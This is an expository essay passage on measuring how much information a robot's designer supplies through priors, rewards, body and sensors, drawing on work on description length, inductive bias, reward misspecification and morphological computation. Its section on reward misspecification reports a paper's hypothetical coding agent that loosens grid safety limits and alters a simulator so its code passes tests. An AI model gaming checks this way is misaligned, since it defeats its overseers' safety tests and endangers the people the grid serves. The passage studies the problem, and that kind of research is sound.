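Description lengths are most useful when the analyst uses one language throughout and finds a large difference between designs. In an invented example, Design A compresses to 900,000 bits and Design B to 600,000. Suppose changing the language could alter each design's complexity by up to 23,560 bits, the size of the WebAssembly interpreter. If the true difference in complexity is 300,000 bits, it would still be at least 252,880 bits in the new language.

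But the file sizes are only upper bounds on the length of the shortest description, so a better encoding of Design A might remove much of the gap. The analyst could invite supporters of Design A to look for one. The difference becomes more believable the harder they search without finding it.

Counting is harder when one of a design's priors is a pretrained network, such as one that uses the joint angles to detect that the robot is about to fall. A network with a million weights, the numbers that training adjusts, takes 32 million bits to write out at the usual 32 bits per weight. That figure can greatly overstate how much the network has learned.

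Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, obtained much shorter descriptions with prequential coding, in which the receiver of a message also trains the network. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same photographs, and Alice wants to send Bob a label for each, such as "dog" or "ship". They agree in advance on the network's layout, the training method and the random numbers it will use. Alice sends the first few labels without using the network, at about 3.3 bits each if there are ten possible labels. Both then train identical networks on those labels.

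Alice encodes the next batch using the network's predictions. A label to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability one half takes 1 bit and one with probability one in a thousand takes about 10. Alice and Bob then both retrain on all the labels so far, and they repeat this until Bob has every label. He can then train the same final network as Alice without her sending any weights.

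The labels for CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training photographs, took 45,300 bits, compared with 166,000 at the fixed rate. The labels for MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, took 4,100 bits instead of 199,000. At 32 bits per weight, the weights alone of similarly accurate networks took more than 428 million bits for CIFAR10 and more than 8.6 million for MNIST.

Bob can reconstruct both the labels and the network from the message. To estimate the network's share, one can subtract from the message's length the bits that the labels would take if Bob already had the finished network. If the labels take 45,000 bits with prequential coding and would take 15,000 with the finished network (an invented figure), the network's share is 30,000 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this subtraction as a crude estimate and calls it "not rigorous".

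*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026) supports the idea with a proof that the prequential regret is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights. The regret is roughly the number of extra bits Alice sends because the network has to learn along the way. The theorem measures the description length relative to the weights that the same training algorithm tends to produce, so it still doesn't count the bits needed to describe the algorithm itself.

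Prequential coding leaves out choices that belong in a robot's total. It assumes that the sender and receiver already know the network's layout, the rule for adjusting its weights and the way of setting their starting values, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) makes explicit. A designer has to specify all of these. The choices also affect the measured length. Blier and Ollivier got a different length for the same type of network when they changed how they trained it. An analyst comparing pretrained networks in Designs A and B would need to use the same training algorithm for both and add the length of its description separately. Blier and Ollivier tested only image classifiers, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for a walking robot.

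A short code also doesn't imply that people did little work. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* cautions that its results on prequential coding do not bound human effort. The 45,300 bits for CIFAR10 don't include the work of collecting and labeling 50,000 photographs.

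## Measuring the information that priors and rewards must carry

Description length depends on the language the analyst chooses, and it counts every detail of a design, even paint that has no effect on walking. Another approach measures how much information relevant to the task the designer has to supply, however the designer writes it down. Researchers have tried this separately for priors and for rewards.

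### Priors and experience

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of a system's intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge of the task (priors) or supplying enough practice (experience). Two robots may cross a floor equally well even though one was programmed with a complete gait and the other learned its gait over a million steps. A fair comparison must account for both priors and experience.

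Chollet measured priors with Kolmogorov complexity. He took the shortest program that does the task to the required standard, and asked how much shorter its description becomes if the learner's initial program is free:

priors = [K(solution) − K(solution | initial program)] / K(solution)

Suppose the shortest walking controller takes 1,000 bits, but only 600 given a program that already assumes the left leg repeats the right leg's movement half a stride later. The priors then supply 40% of the solution (all figures invented). Adding chess openings to that program would not change this percentage, because they don't shorten the controller. The formula therefore ignores irrelevant detail, but it shares the other drawbacks of Kolmogorov complexity.

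### The share of hypotheses that generalise

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, also treated priors as whatever the training data leave out, but they used probabilities instead of program lengths. A hypothesis here is one complete rule for turning inputs into outputs, such as a policy that turns joint angles into motor commands. The analyst first chooses a hypothesis space, a very broad collection of such rules, and keeps only those that fit the training data. Some of these will also do well on new cases, with an error no greater than a chosen limit ε. The information that the priors must supply is

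I = −log₂ P(error on new cases ≤ ε | the hypothesis fits the training data)

If one in a million of the remaining hypotheses does well, the priors have to supply about 20 bits, because it takes about 20 halvings to get from a million candidates to one. This figure depends on the task and its training data, not on the learning program. It rises if the analyst requires a smaller error and falls with more training data.

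Nobody can check every rule in such a large space, so Boopathy and colleagues calculated an approximate upper bound. They treated the rules that fit the data as points in a region of radius R, and counted a point as a success if it was within a small distance r of the correct rule. If the region has D dimensions, the share of successes is (r/R)^D, so the information is D × log₂(R/r). If r is half of R, each dimension adds one bit.

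D is roughly the number of values needed to specify a rule, minus those the training data determine. It grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the input can vary. For example, if we divide each input's range into ten steps and the rule assigns an output to every combination, three sensor readings require 1,000 outputs and seven require 10 million. Finer steps also increase D, but much more slowly than extra inputs do.

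The resulting bounds are about 10¹⁶ bits for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 3 × 10³² bits for the CIFAR10 photographs. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the main text gives about 10⁴¹ bits and an appendix about 10⁴³. The bounds for three control tasks with simulated bodies (an arm called Reacher, a one-legged Hopper and a running Half-Cheetah) fall in a similar range, and are higher for bodies with more sensor readings and motors.

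Boopathy and colleagues also estimated how much information different kinds of model contribute. On CIFAR10, they credited a simple linear model with 2.25 × 10³² bits and a large vision transformer, a modern type of neural network, with 3.51 × 10³². They calculated each figure as the number of bits needed to reach the trained model's error. Two models with the same error on a task therefore get the same figure, even if one model's designer built in much more information than the other's.

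### Many bits from a short statement

The programs behind these models are short, and the models are many orders of magnitude smaller than the bounds. Designers did not have to write 10³² bits because a short statement can exclude nearly all of a very large space.

Boopathy and colleagues give the example of a learner that must classify two MNIST digits at once. The bound rises from about 10¹⁶ bits for one digit to at least 10²⁶ for the pair, because the space now includes rules in which the second digit affects the answer for the first. A designer can exclude all of those rules by telling the program to treat the two images separately. Boopathy and colleagues suggest that neural networks may supply so much information in this way, by breaking a large input into smaller parts.

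Another of their examples is a version of ImageNet in which the right answer is always zero. A program for this task takes a few characters. But if the analyst keeps the hypothesis space used for the real ImageNet, the bound is 3.55 × 10⁴¹ bits for both tasks, and for any rule picked at random from the space. This is because all the rules in the space count equally, however simple they are. If the analyst instead builds the space to suit the all-zero task, it contains only one rule and the bound is 0 bits.

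The amount of information measured in a prior depends on the choice of hypothesis space, much as description length depends on the choice of language. However, the choice of hypothesis space can change the result by far more than the length of a translator between two languages, which limits how much a change of language can affect description length. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to add the information in priors to the information in a body, since the first number could be almost anything.

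### Estimating the share from samples

In *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) made the choice of hypothesis space an explicit part of the definition and replaced the upper bound with an estimate. They first sample hypotheses fitted to the training data, for instance by training many networks from different random starting weights. They then measure each one's error on new cases and fit a smooth curve to these errors. The curve gives the probability of an error below the limit, even if no hypothesis in the sample did that well.

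They compared a very broad space of smooth functions, defined by a formula called a Gaussian kernel, with a space containing only neural networks with nine layers of 512 units. The tasks included balancing an inverted pendulum and recognising handwritten characters in Omniglot, where the learner sees one example each of several unfamiliar characters and has to identify another example of one of them.

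| Task | Upper bound from 2023 (bits) | Kernel space (bits) | Neural networks (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 4.41 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | 1.48 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR10 | 3.43 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 1.79 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The pendulum and Omniglot tasks changed slightly between the two years, but that can't explain differences this large. Boopathy and colleagues attribute the differences to a more precise method and possibly a more restricted space. The four tasks are in the same order in every column, which is some evidence that the measure captures a real difference between the tasks.

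The larger estimates rely heavily on the fitted curve. A sample of 100 neural networks can directly show a share as small as about one in 100, or 6.6 bits. For the 100,000 hypotheses drawn from the kernel space, the limit is about 16.6 bits. A figure of 1,925.6 bits means a share smaller than one in 10⁵⁷⁹, so it depends on the shape of the curve far beyond any error the researchers measured. They proved that the error from limited sampling shrinks as the sample grows, but the proof has a separate term for how well the curve fits, which a larger sample doesn't reduce.

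On the pendulum task, about half of the trained networks were good enough, so the priors had to supply only 1 more bit. For MNIST, restricting the space to neural networks reduced the requirement from 2,568 bits to 37.6. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that choosing to use a neural network supplies much more information than choosing between architectures. A designer makes that first choice with one line of code that calls a standard library, and most analysts would put the library in the baseline. A task can therefore require a lot of information even when the designer does very little of the work.

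The same idea could work for Designs A and B if successes are common enough to count. In a hypothetical test, an analyst trains 1,000 policies for each robot with the same learning program and amount of practice. Eight of Design A's policies and 250 of Design B's reach the pass mark, so Design A still needs about 7 bits and Design B needs 2. The designer of Design A can supply the 7 bits by training about 125 policies and keeping one that works, which takes computer time but hardly any thought. The 5-bit difference can't be credited to the legs alone, because the robots' sensors and rewards also differ.

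### The message behind a reward

A reward function usually expresses only part of what its designer wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much of this the function must express before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. They are mainly concerned with catastrophic behaviour by future AI systems, but their result also gives a minimum size for the specification of a reward.

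They distinguish the true reward r\*, which scores every outcome as the designer would, from the proxy reward r̂, which the agent maximises. The difference between them is a misspecification. One of their examples is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer can correct any one fault like this after noticing it, but can't list all possible faults in advance.

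The mutual information between the true reward r\* and the proxy r̂, written I(r\*; r̂), is the number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. If there were 1,024 equally likely candidates for the true reward and the proxy narrowed them to 64, the mutual information would be 4 bits.

Suppose the designer sends a message of k bits, which might be a piece of code or a set of human judgments, and the proxy is constructed from this message alone. A message of k bits can carry at most k bits of information about anything, and a proxy built from it can't contain more information about the designer's wishes than the message did. Therefore

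k ≥ I(r\*; r̂)

This inequality gives a lower limit on the length of a description, whereas a compressed file gives an upper limit. It also does not count anything in the message unrelated to the designer's wishes. But it is an average over all the wishes the designer might have had, so it does not give the minimum length of a particular reward function.

### The theorem and its two factors

Marklund and colleagues then calculate how large the mutual information must be. They score outcomes from −1 to 1 and compare two uninformed ways of acting. A humanoid robot with a random policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward may rearrange the world to suit that reward, and almost any such change is bad for people. They set a safety threshold, s, between the average true rewards in these two cases and call anything below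 it catastrophic.

The theorem also needs an uninformed level, u. This is the average true reward when the agent maximises the best reward function that anyone could choose without knowing the designer's wishes or the agent's surroundings, plus half the standard deviation. Finally, the attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its surroundings can bring it about, averaged over the surroundings it might be in. If *a* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, an agent that maximises the proxy can reach the threshold on average only if

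I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/a) × D(s ‖ u)

where D(s ‖ u) = s log₂(s/u) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − u)). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability differs from another.

For example, if the threshold is 0.5, the uninformed level is 0.01 and the attainability is 0.001 (all invented values), then D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or 2.82 − 0.49, which is about 2.33 bits. Multiplying by 1,000 gives roughly 2,330 bits.

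A simplified case from the paper shows why the two factors multiply. With the same numbers, each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe and a 0.1% chance of being attainable, independently of the others. This is equivalent to dividing the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups and drawing one as the set the agent can reach. From that group, the agent picks the outcome with the highest proxy reward.

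The designer doesn't know in advance which group will be drawn, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in enough of the groups. With no information, the top-ranked outcome would be safe in 1% of them. Raising that to the 50% threshold takes at least 2.33 bits per group on average. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help with any other, so the designer has to supply this information for all 1,000 groups.

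Marklund and colleagues describe the result as a contingency plan, a list of acceptable outcomes long enough that the agent can probably reach one of them. The length of the list affects the bound more than the difficulty of finding each entry does. A tenfold fall in the uninformed level, from 0.01 to 0.001, raises the bound from 2,330 bits to about 3,980, while a tenfold fall in the attainability raises it from 2,330 to 23,300.

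For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and by one estimate specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular record is extremely unlikely to be attainable, so the list might need millions or billions of entries. These figures are rough guesses, since nobody has measured attainability for a real system.

### Similar outcomes and limited agents

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another. This is untrue of walking, since a designer who is happy for the robot to cross the room in 10 seconds will also be happy with 10.1 seconds. A reward for forward speed covers both outcomes without listing either.

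Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem, which groups outcomes into cells. The true reward is the same throughout each cell and independent between cells. The bound has the same form, except that *a* is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. An agent can reach a cell by reaching any outcome in it, so *a* may be larger and the bound smaller.

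They doubt that this helps much. If the surroundings are deterministic and all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same circumstances, the cell is no more attainable than a single outcome, and the bound doesn't fall. But that condition seems unlikely to hold for a walking robot. The cell "reached the far wall upright" includes some movements that work on a dry floor and others that work on a wet one, so the robot can reach the cell on either. If the cell's attainability were 0.9, the bound in the example would fall from 2,330 bits to about 2.6. A designer might still need a much longer reward, but the theorem would not prove it. The strength of the result for real tasks therefore depends on how similar outcomes are grouped, and the paper leaves more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

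The theorem also requires the designer's wishes to be independent of what the agent can attain. People often choose goals because they are attainable, as the designer of a walking robot does.

Another assumption is that the agent knows its surroundings completely and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. No present walking robot comes close to this. Marklund and colleagues show that the outcome can be quite different for a weaker agent that earns proxy reward but is penalized for moving away from the best uninformed policies. Some proxy and some strength of penalty will make this agent do better than those policies, however few bits the designer supplies, provided that some of those policies turn out better than others in practice. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

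A designer who trains an ordinary robot may therefore manage with a far shorter reward than the theorem requires, but the same reward might become unsafe with a better learning algorithm. If two robots have identical bodies, the one with the stronger algorithm may need more information in its reward.

### A body that rules out some outcomes

Marklund and colleagues do not discuss whether a different body would change the bound, so the following is an inference from their theorem and simplified case. In the theorem, whether a body with fewer possible outcomes needs a shorter reward depends on which outcomes the body rules out, even though fewer things can go wrong.

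If a new body makes every outcome, good or bad, half as attainable, the attainability in the example falls from 0.001 to 0.0005 and the bound doubles to about 4,660 bits. The designer has to list more outcomes as acceptable, because the robot is less likely to be able to reach any given one.

A body helps if it rules out mostly bad outcomes. Suppose joint stops prevent enough harmful movements to raise the safe share of reachable outcomes from 1% to 10%. In the simplified case, the information needed per group falls from 2.33 bits to 0.74. If there are still 1,000 groups, the total falls to about 740 bits. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because what the robot can attain now depends on what the designer wants.

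This supports the reduction claim for the reward. But to put the stops in the right places, the designer had to know which movements were harmful, and the 740 bits don't include that knowledge. A defender of the conservation claim could argue that the missing 1,590 bits are now in the joints. The calculation can't settle this, because one stop that takes only 8 bits to specify might exclude thousands of harmful movements, or the designer might need hundreds of stops.

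### A backflip taught by 900 comparisons

An older experiment shows roughly how much information a person supplies to teach one movement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) taught the simulated one-legged Hopper to do backflips without writing a reward for them. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned a reward that scored the preferred clips higher, and the robot practised with that reward while the person judged new clips.

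The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat the movement after about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time. In a post about the work, OpenAI reported that its researchers had also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that the resulting flip was less elegant. The comparisons saved at least an hour. However, this was a single informal trial reported by the method's developers, and the times exclude the work of developing the reward-learning system.

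A choice between two clips carries at most 1 bit, so 900 choices carry at most 900 bits. The person could also answer that the clips were equally good or impossible to compare. With four possible answers, each answer carries at most 2 bits, so the maximum is 1,800 bits. By the message inequality, the answers could have given the learned reward at most that much information about what the person wanted.

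This is less than the 2,330 bits in the worked example, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. The values in the example are invented, and Hopper's learning algorithm was far from perfect. The person also kept answering questions while the robot learned, whereas the theorem applies to a reward that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues expect continuing feedback to reduce what the designer must specify at the start, because the designer can respond to what the agent does. Christiano and colleagues found something similar. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in the video game Pong but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies.

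Learning a reward from human choices has since become common, especially for large language models, and is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Marklund and colleagues note that developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the model they started from. The penalty limits how far the trained model can exploit errors in the learned reward. It also means the starting model supplies much of the behaviour that the human choices don't specify.

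## Measuring what the body and the sensors contribute

An analyst can measure a body's contribution indirectly, by comparing how much work a controller must do in different bodies. If Design B's springy legs work with simpler commands than Design A's stiff ones, the difference in complexity is some measure of what the springs contribute. Researchers have measured this difference in bits per second and by the size of the network a robot needs. They have also worked out which sensors can replace others.

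### Coarsening the signals until the movement fails

In *Muscles Reduce Neuronal Information Load*, Haeufle, Wochner and colleagues (2020) define control effort as the least information a controller must process to produce a given movement with a given body. To find it, they take a simulated body that already moves properly and make the controller's signals coarser until the movement fails.

Suppose a motor accepts 16 different commands and the controller sends it 20 a second. Each command takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the motor receives 80 bits a second. The analyst then allows only 4 different commands, sent 10 times a second, and the robot still walks on 20 bits a second. If any further coarsening makes it fall, its control effort is 20 bits a second. For several signals, the formula is

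I = Σᵢ mᵢ log₂ nᵢ

where *nᵢ* is the number of values signal *i* can take and *mᵢ* is the number of updates during the movement. This treats all values as equally likely. At the end of the search, Haeufle and colleagues correct for how often each value actually occurred. For example, a motor that is off three quarters of the time and otherwise fully on takes about 0.81 bits per command instead of 1.

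A model with 14 muscles has 28 of these numbers to reduce, too many to try every combination. The search therefore coarsens all the signals together, then one at a time, and then tests small combined changes. It can miss a better combination, so the result is an upper bound on the true minimum. For one simulated arm, the search found a solution at 310 bits, while two standard search methods had reached 385 and 472 bits after 1,000 rounds. If an analyst searches harder for one body than for the other, the measured results could therefore differ even when the true minimums are the same.

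The group first applied the method in 2014 to a simple model of hopping with a single actuator. Hopping took 32 bits with a muscle and a simple reflex, and 660 bits, about 20 times as many, with a DC motor and a standard feedback controller.

### Pointing and walking

In 2020 Haeufle and colleagues tested two more complicated movements, each with simulated muscles and with idealised motors that turn the joints directly. In the first, an arm with a shoulder and an elbow had to bring its fingertip to rest within 2.5 centimetres of a target, using either six muscles or two motors. In the second, a two-legged model had to walk for five seconds without falling, at a speed within 6% of 1.33 metres per second. The model had either six motors or 14 muscles controlled by reflexes that used 24 sensor signals.

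One test of the muscle-driven models coarsened the commands leaving the controller, and another coarsened the sensor readings entering it. The test of the motors coarsened only the commands.

| Movement | Muscles, commands (bits per second) | Muscles, sensor readings (bits per second) | Motors, commands (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 67.5 | 222.5 | 310.3 |
| Walking | 1,490 | 1,290 | 3,280 |

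Comparing commands with commands, the motors took 4.6 times as much information as the muscles for pointing and 2.2 times as much for walking.

The pointing result is better evidence about the body, because the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained both controllers. The muscle-driven arm received its sensor readings 30 milliseconds late, as an animal would, while the motor-driven arm had no delay. This difference doesn't explain the muscles' advantage, because when Haeufle and colleagues added a delay to the motor-driven arm, its control effort went up. The gap would therefore have been wider if both arms had a delay.

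In the walking test, the controllers differed as well as the bodies. The muscles had reflexes, while the motors had a feedback controller that followed joint angles recorded from the muscle-driven walk. Haeufle and colleagues reported results for this controller's two best groups of settings. One needed 3,280 bits a second and the other 6,460, so the choice of settings changed the result almost as much as the choice of body. A different kind of controller might have lowered the motors' figure further, but the figure would have been higher if it had included the information in the recorded joint angles.

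Muscles don't always need less control effort than motors. Haeufle and colleagues describe an imaginary one-joint arm that has to push equally hard at every angle. A motor can do this with one constant command, so its control effort is zero. A muscle's force changes with its length, so it needs a different command at each angle.

A working robot also processes much more information than the minimum. Haeufle and colleagues estimated that MABEL, a real two-legged robot with springs in its drive, processes about 64,000 bits a second, roughly 20 times as much as the motor-driven model at its minimum. They say nobody would control a robot at this limit, because the robot would be on the verge of instability. At the minimum, the model's ankle motors mostly switched between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other.

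### Bits per second and the length of a program

A lower control effort doesn't necessarily mean a shorter program. The sine-wave controller that Raffin and colleagues tested on a four-legged robot had fewer than 25 adjustable numbers, but it sent a command to every joint many times a second. Control effort includes each of those commands, even though a few numbers determine them.

The units also differ, because a description length is a fixed number of bits, whereas the total information in the commands grows for as long as the robot moves. Suppose Design B's controller needs 1,500 fewer bits a second than Design A's (an invented figure). At 8 bits per setting, Design B's body takes 112 more bits to describe. If the analyst simply subtracted the bits saved from the bits added, the springs would make up for their longer description in less than a tenth of a second of walking. Almost any body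 that simplified the commands at all would do the same if the robot walked long enough.

In reinforcement learning, the designer doesn't write the commands, but a body that works with coarse commands might still save the designer work by letting the robot learn faster or manage with a simpler reward. Haeufle and colleagues did not test this. They rewarded both arms for being close to the target and for using little activation or torque, and did not look for the shortest reward that would work with each arm.

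### How small a controller can be

In *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014) measure the size of the controller instead of the flow of signals. They ask how small a neural network can be and still produce every behaviour that a given body allows.

A policy can be pictured as a table with a row for each sensor reading and a column for each action. Each entry is the probability of taking that action after that reading. The probabilities in a row add up to 1, so a table with three readings and two actions has three free numbers, one per row.

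The body makes many differences between policies irrelevant. If a knee is already against its stop, the commands "straighten gently" and "straighten hard" leave it in the same place. Two policies that differ only in how often they choose each of these commands therefore produce the same behaviour. Sensors have a similar effect, because a controller can't respond differently to two situations that give the same reading. Montúfar and colleagues define the embodied behaviour dimension, *d*, as the number of independent ways in which a change of policy can change what happens next.

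In the example with three free numbers, each policy is a point in a cube. If the body and surroundings leave only two independent ways to change the behaviour, *d* is 2 and the possible behaviours form a flat shape, like the cube's shadow. Many policies produce the same behaviour, just as many points in the cube fall on the same point of the shadow. The faces of the cube cast the same shadow as the whole cube, so the controller can produce every possible behaviour with policies on the faces, where at least one of the three probabilities is 0 or 1. For any given behaviour, it needs to choose at random after at most two of the three readings.

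In general, if *N* different sensor readings occur, a policy with at most *N* + *d* non-zero entries can produce any behaviour the body allows. Montúfar and colleagues applied this to the conditional restricted Boltzmann machine, a network in which a layer of hidden units connects the inputs to randomly chosen outputs. They proved that the number of hidden units, *m*, is large enough if

m ≥ N + d − 1

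Without the body's constraints, the network might have to represent every possible policy. The number of hidden units it needs would then grow exponentially with the number of inputs and outputs.

### A six-legged walker with 65 hidden units

Montúfar and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated six-legged robot with 12 joints. They rounded each joint angle and each command to one of 16 values, so the network had 48 on-off inputs and 48 on-off outputs. By their formula, a network that could represent every policy for this robot would need at least 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units.

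But they wanted the robot to reproduce only one gait. They recorded 100,000 sensor readings and removed the rarest as noise, keeping 80% of the data. This left 63 different readings. They estimated from the recordings that *d* was 3, so the bound was 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units.

To check this, they trained 100 networks of each size from 1 to 100 hidden units to imitate the gait, and tested each network ten times. The original gait covered 20.6 metres in 30 seconds. The best distance for each size approached this figure at about 65 hidden units, as the theory predicted.

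The number 65 depends partly on the choice to keep 80% of the data, though Montúfar and colleagues made that choice before they had the walking results. It also depends on both the body and the gait, because a robot that repeats one gait produces few of the sensor readings its body allows. The estimate of *d* probably has the same problem, since it came from recordings in which the robot did little besides repeat one gait. If the robot also had to turn or climb, it would probably need a larger network.

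The bound also applies to only one type of network. The network used here has 65 hidden units and 6,353 parameters, but Montúfar and colleagues had generated the original gait with a controller that moved the joints in sine waves, which takes far fewer parameters to describe. Using the network's size to measure specification complexity would therefore greatly overestimate what it takes to specify this gait.

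### Learning may take a more complex controller

Montúfar and colleagues set aside how best to train the network and counted only the best of 1,000 test runs at each size. In *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, Langer and Ay (2022) studied the controller while the agent was still learning.

The simulated agents are small round bodies that move around a racetrack and have to avoid touching the walls. An agent has two feelers that detect a wall ahead, a touch sensor, and a controller with two on-off units. It can move forward quickly or slowly, or turn left or right. If it touches a wall, it is stuck until it turns away.

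Langer and Ay measured two things as the agents learned. One was integrated information, which is how much each controller unit's next state depends on the other unit's present state, once its own present state and the sensor readings are known. The other was

I(S(t+1); S(t) | A(t))

which is how much the present sensor reading S(t) helps to predict the next one when the action A(t) is known. They call this quantity morphological computation, a name that Müller and Hoffmann would dispute. It is high when the body and surroundings lead predictably from one reading to the next.

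Most of the agents in the main experiment had to learn to predict their next sensor reading while learning how to move. Langer and Ay ran some with a complete controller and others with the connection between the two controller units removed. Over 20,000 steps, the agents with the complete controller were free of the walls 15.21% of the time on average. Those without the connection averaged 8.01%, hardly better than the 7.95% for agents that moved at random.

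Langer and Ay counted an agent as successful if it was free more than 16.8% of the time, a threshold they chose because a third of the complete agents reached it. Only 2.1% of the agents without the connection were successful. In successful complete agents, integrated information rose during the first 400 steps and then fell to between 0.05 and 0.15. In unsuccessful ones, it stayed at about 0.3 to 0.38. The successful agents also had more morphological computation, 1.64 on average compared with 1.5.

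The rise and fall could just be a side effect of learning, so removing the connection is the stronger evidence that learning required it. Some agents didn't have to learn to predict because they could use the recorded statistics of their surroundings directly. They did much better, and the connection made almost no difference to them (33.83% with it and 33.69% without). The complex controller therefore seems to have been necessary for learning to predict, but not for avoiding walls.

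This is compatible with the theory of cheap control. Montúfar and colleagues measured how large a network must be to represent a finished behaviour, while Langer and Ay measured how much the parts of a controller influence one another during learning. A small controller may be enough for a robot with a suitable body to walk, even if the robot could not have learned to walk with that controller. Langer and Ay's successful agents also ended up with low integrated information, as one would expect if a good body simplifies control.

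For Design B, this means a simple finished gait doesn't guarantee that a simple learning program is enough. If the designer chose the smallest network that could produce the gait, training might fail, and the designer would have to look for a larger one. This inference is tentative because it comes from agents with two controller units and one task, and most of those agents were stuck against a wall most of the time.

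Among successful agents, longer feelers went with more morphological computation and less integrated information. This trend continued until the feelers were so long that they almost always detected a wall, after which extra length no longer helped.

### Replacing one sensor with another

Two robots can do the same job with sensors that have almost nothing in common, which makes it hard to compare what their designers had to provide. Donald (1995) developed a theory for such comparisons in *On information invariants in robotics*. In *Information Invariants for Distributed Manipulation*, Donald, Jennings and Rus applied it to a pair of real robots that push boxes and couches.

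A designer can trade six resources against one another: a robot's memory, communication between robots, changes the robots make to their surroundings, sensing, computation, and the mechanics of the task. A robot can store information in its surroundings, for example by moving an object that another robot can then sense. System A reduces to system B if an engineer can build A by moving and rewiring B's parts and adding a limited number of connections.

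In the main example, two robots push side by side against the flat face of a box. The box moves straight ahead as long as its centre of friction lies between them. Otherwise it starts to turn, and the robots have to shift sideways along its face. To do this, they have to know which way the box is turning.

In one version, each robot has an odometer, which measures how far it has travelled. One robot sends its distance to the other, which compares the two distances and sends back the direction of turning as a 2-bit message. In the other version, each robot measures the angle θ between the direction in which it is pushing and a line at right angles to the face of the box. If the robots' paths are a distance 2*r* apart and one robot is a distance *E* ahead of the other, then

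2r tan θ = E

With paths 1 metre apart, a lead of 10 centimetres corresponds to an angle of about 5.7 degrees. The angle increases with the lead and changes sign when the other robot is in front. Each robot can therefore tell from the change in the angle which way the box is turning, without exchanging messages or knowing *r*.

Donald and colleagues build the angle system out of the distance system in the following steps:

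1. Remove both odometers and add a source of the angle θ that both robots can read.
2. Use the memory that held the robots' starting distance apart to hold the starting angle, and use the existing parts for subtraction to find the change.
3. Use the connection that carried a distance between the robots to carry the angle to one of them.
4. Add a new connection to carry the angle to the other robot, because the remaining 2-bit connection is too narrow.

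If the robots measure the angle to one of 256 values, the new connection has to carry 8 bits. In the notation of the paper, the result is

angle system ≤₁ distance system − 2 odometers + angle source

where the subscript is the number of added connections. Donald and colleagues suspect that no rearrangement could avoid the extra connection if the two systems must give identical outputs, but they had not proved it.

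Donald and colleagues conclude that the angle source can replace the two odometers, apart from the added connection. This applies only to pushing a box in a straight line. A robot that had to stop after exactly ten metres would still need a way to measure distance. The conclusion also assumes that neither system contains unnecessary parts, which they could support only with practical experience.

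Later researchers looked for the minimum a robot needs. In *Localization with Limited Sensing* (2007), O'Kane and LaValle studied how a robot with a map of a room can work out where it is. They found a method for a robot with a compass and a contact sensor, and proved that no method exists if the robot can measure only its own turns instead of its compass direction. In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023), Sakcak, Timperi, Weinstein and LaValle proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is a smallest set of internal states that is enough for a given task and hardware.

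This kind of analysis could help compare Designs A and B. Suppose Design A measures its ankle angles and Design B has only a switch under each foot (an invented detail). A reduction might show that the switches and a clock can do the same job as the ankle sensors on a level floor. It would list what the designer gave up and what replaced it, but it wouldn't produce a total. If neither set of sensors reduced to the other, the analyst couldn't rank them.

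### Muscles and sensors as free parts

Donald and colleagues acknowledge a more basic gap. They describe a sensor that outputs a single bit, which is 1 if the scene it looks at contains a grandmother. The sensor must contain a great deal of information about what grandmothers look like, but their theory treats it as a sealed component and measures only its output. They considered measuring what is inside and concluded that this "could be very difficult".

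Their own angle source is a milder case. It counts as one component, but they could build it from a ring of bump sensors and a procedure for turning the robot until it is square to the box. Somebody would have to decide where to put the sensors and write the procedure.

The comparison of muscles and motors similarly leaves out the design of the muscles themselves. Haeufle and colleagues made the motor-driven models by removing the muscles from the muscle-driven ones. Each simulated muscle has a force that depends on its length and speed, an elastic tendon, and a delay in responding to signals. Specifying these takes numbers and equations that the idealised motors don't need. Control effort counts only the signals, so a muscle with a hundred carefully chosen settings would get the same score as one with five if both worked with the same commands.

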